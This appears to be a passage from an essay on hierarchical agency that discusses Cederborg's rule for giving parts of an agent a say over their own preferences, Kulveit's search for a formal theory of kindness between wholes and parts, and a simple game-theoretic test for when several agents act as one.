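A cell cannot approve of anything, so a guardian would have to decide for it. When a patient is unconscious, a relative or a court may decide for her, often by asking what she would have wanted. A cell has never wanted anything as the patient has, so its guardian could ask only what would keep it alive and working. Requiring the guardian's approval would then add nothing to a requirement to consider the cell's welfare.

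Approval makes slightly more sense for a drive. If the woman with a grudge decides to phone her sister and feels no reluctance, we might say that the grudge has approved. But she could also feel no reluctance because somebody has weakened the grudge.

Kulveit describes a similar problem with cults in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). Cult members approve of what they are doing, and their preferences match the cult's very closely. Yet Kulveit thinks that they have lost some of their ability to act for themselves, and that the cult has gained from that loss. Their approval doesn't show that membership is good for them, because the cult helped to produce that approval.

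To avoid this, we could ask what a drive would have approved of before anyone tried to change it. That would protect the drive from manipulation, but also from most kinds of improvement. The man's wish to be rid of his heroin craving is a preference about the craving that expresses no concern for the craving's welfare. Under Cederborg's rule, an AI would have to ignore that wish as long as the craving would object.

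Cederborg recognises that his rule can conflict with what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to change, and everyone feels equally strongly. They have no views about personal freedom, they all agree that the group's will is for Dave to stop, and the AI can alter him without side effects. The AI must either go against the group's will or give Dave no say over a preference about himself. Cederborg concludes that no AI can be relied on both to do what a group wants and to give each member this kind of influence.

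Cederborg's argument needs only one possible group in which the two aims conflict, and Dave's group is an example. The conflict doesn't have to arise in most real groups, which contain people who care about personal freedom and so might well want to leave Dave alone.

The same conflict can arise in a person. Suppose a woman bites her nails, and every part of her except the habit wants to stop. An AI that gave the habit a say over its own future would have to leave it alone, against her wishes.

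Cederborg can defend his rule for humanity by saying that it overrides nobody, because on his account no group with a will of its own existed before somebody chose how to combine people's wishes. He can't use this defense in the woman's case, because he also holds that an individual exists before any extrapolation and can object to the result. If an AI protected her nail-biting from her, it would override her for the sake of something that probably can't be miserable, though we know she can.

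That defence of the woman is less convincing to someone who thinks she too has no settled will until her parts' wishes are combined. The defence also matters less if she wants the protection. A woman who wants her old fears to fade gently, or who is as fond of her cells as the commenter was, can ask for a rule that protects them. An AI that followed the rule would be doing what she wants, but her parts would be safe only as long as she kept wanting them protected.

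### A theory of kindness to parts

Kulveit wants a theory that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. In *Hierarchical Agency* he contrasts people who suppress many of their motives, in something like an internal dictatorship, with his own aim of cooperation between desires that "trust the whole". He told Filan that he wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and also to drink good tea and spend time with his partner. He hopes that each of these desires does better as part of him than it would otherwise. Similarly, a family that works well can act as a unit while making its members more capable.

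He requires a whole and its parts to be the same type of thing. This rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract can't vote at the next level up. He also wants the mathematical objects to have something like goals and beliefs. The theory should also describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels, a company that wants its employees to be more loyal, or a cult that gains power by taking it from its members.

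Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people understood cooperation and conflict informally but had no precise way to describe them. Existing theories meet some of his requirements. Voting theory describes how members influence a group's decision, but it cannot easily express what the group wants its members to become. The objects in Cartesian frames, a formalism for separating an agent from its environment, have no goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perceiving and acting both reduce the difference between what a brain predicts and what it senses. It represents goals as a kind of belief, and influence can run both up and down between levels. But he told Filan in 2024 that his group had not yet turned it into the theory he wants.

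Influence also runs both ways in a market, because traders set the prices and the prices determine which traders prosper. Apart from the disadvantage for parts that are short of computing power, Kulveit worries that traders can do little except bid. Filan mentioned one design in which small agents bid to control a larger agent's actions, and each receives some money to bid with however badly it has done. If a woman's drives worked like this, her wish to paint could lose to her ambition for months and still save enough to win control of a weekend. The steady income guarantees a weak part an occasional turn, though perhaps too rarely to do it much good.

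Kulveit thinks that much of the kindness wholes now show their parts exists because they need those parts. He gives the example of countries that live off oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because their governments depend less on what ordinary people can do. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are democratic despite being rich in resources. Kulveit replied that they probably had good institutions first, and that he expected only a general tendency. He fears that companies and states will gradually move their thinking from human brains to AI, and that people will lose bargaining power as a result.

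This parallels the uploading case more closely than Cederborg's fanatics do. A woman who uploads can stay alive without her cells, and a state that runs on AI might no longer need its citizens. Either could do great harm without hating anyone. But citizens, unlike cells, can see the change coming and bargain while others still need them.

Several readers doubted that the theory Kulveit wants is possible or useful. One repeated the neuroscientific objection to subagents. Another warned that in physics the large-scale laws can look completely different from the small-scale ones, so the same mathematics might not suit both a whole and its parts. A third pointed out that economists and psychologists understand complicated systems by combining many partial tools, and rarely rely on one formal theory. Kulveit answered that a definition of good change in someone's values would have to still work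 when an increasingly intelligent system applies it. He thinks an equation is more likely to keep its meaning than a word like "honesty".

A commenter also asked if the main question was simply whether the agent at the top had the right goals. Kulveit replied that the whole isn't always more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society can be an agent of a sort and still have much less power than its student members.

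One later reviewer was not entirely convinced by Kulveit's approach but took up the question of when several agents count as one. In the reviewer's deliberately very simple model, a choice counts as intended if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. The same test applies to one agent or several together.

Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each player's choice can pass the test, but the pair's choice fails it. A player might want to match the other and believe that the other would always choose the opposite of a definite heads or tails, so tossing is the best option. For the pair, two tosses make all four combinations of heads and tails equally likely, and whatever the pair wanted, it could do at least as well by choosing one of those combinations directly. If both players choose heads, the pair passes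 the test too.

The model treats individuals and groups the same way, as Kulveit wants. But it doesn't measure whether a player is better off in the pair, so it can't yet distinguish a family that helps its members from a cult that exploits them.
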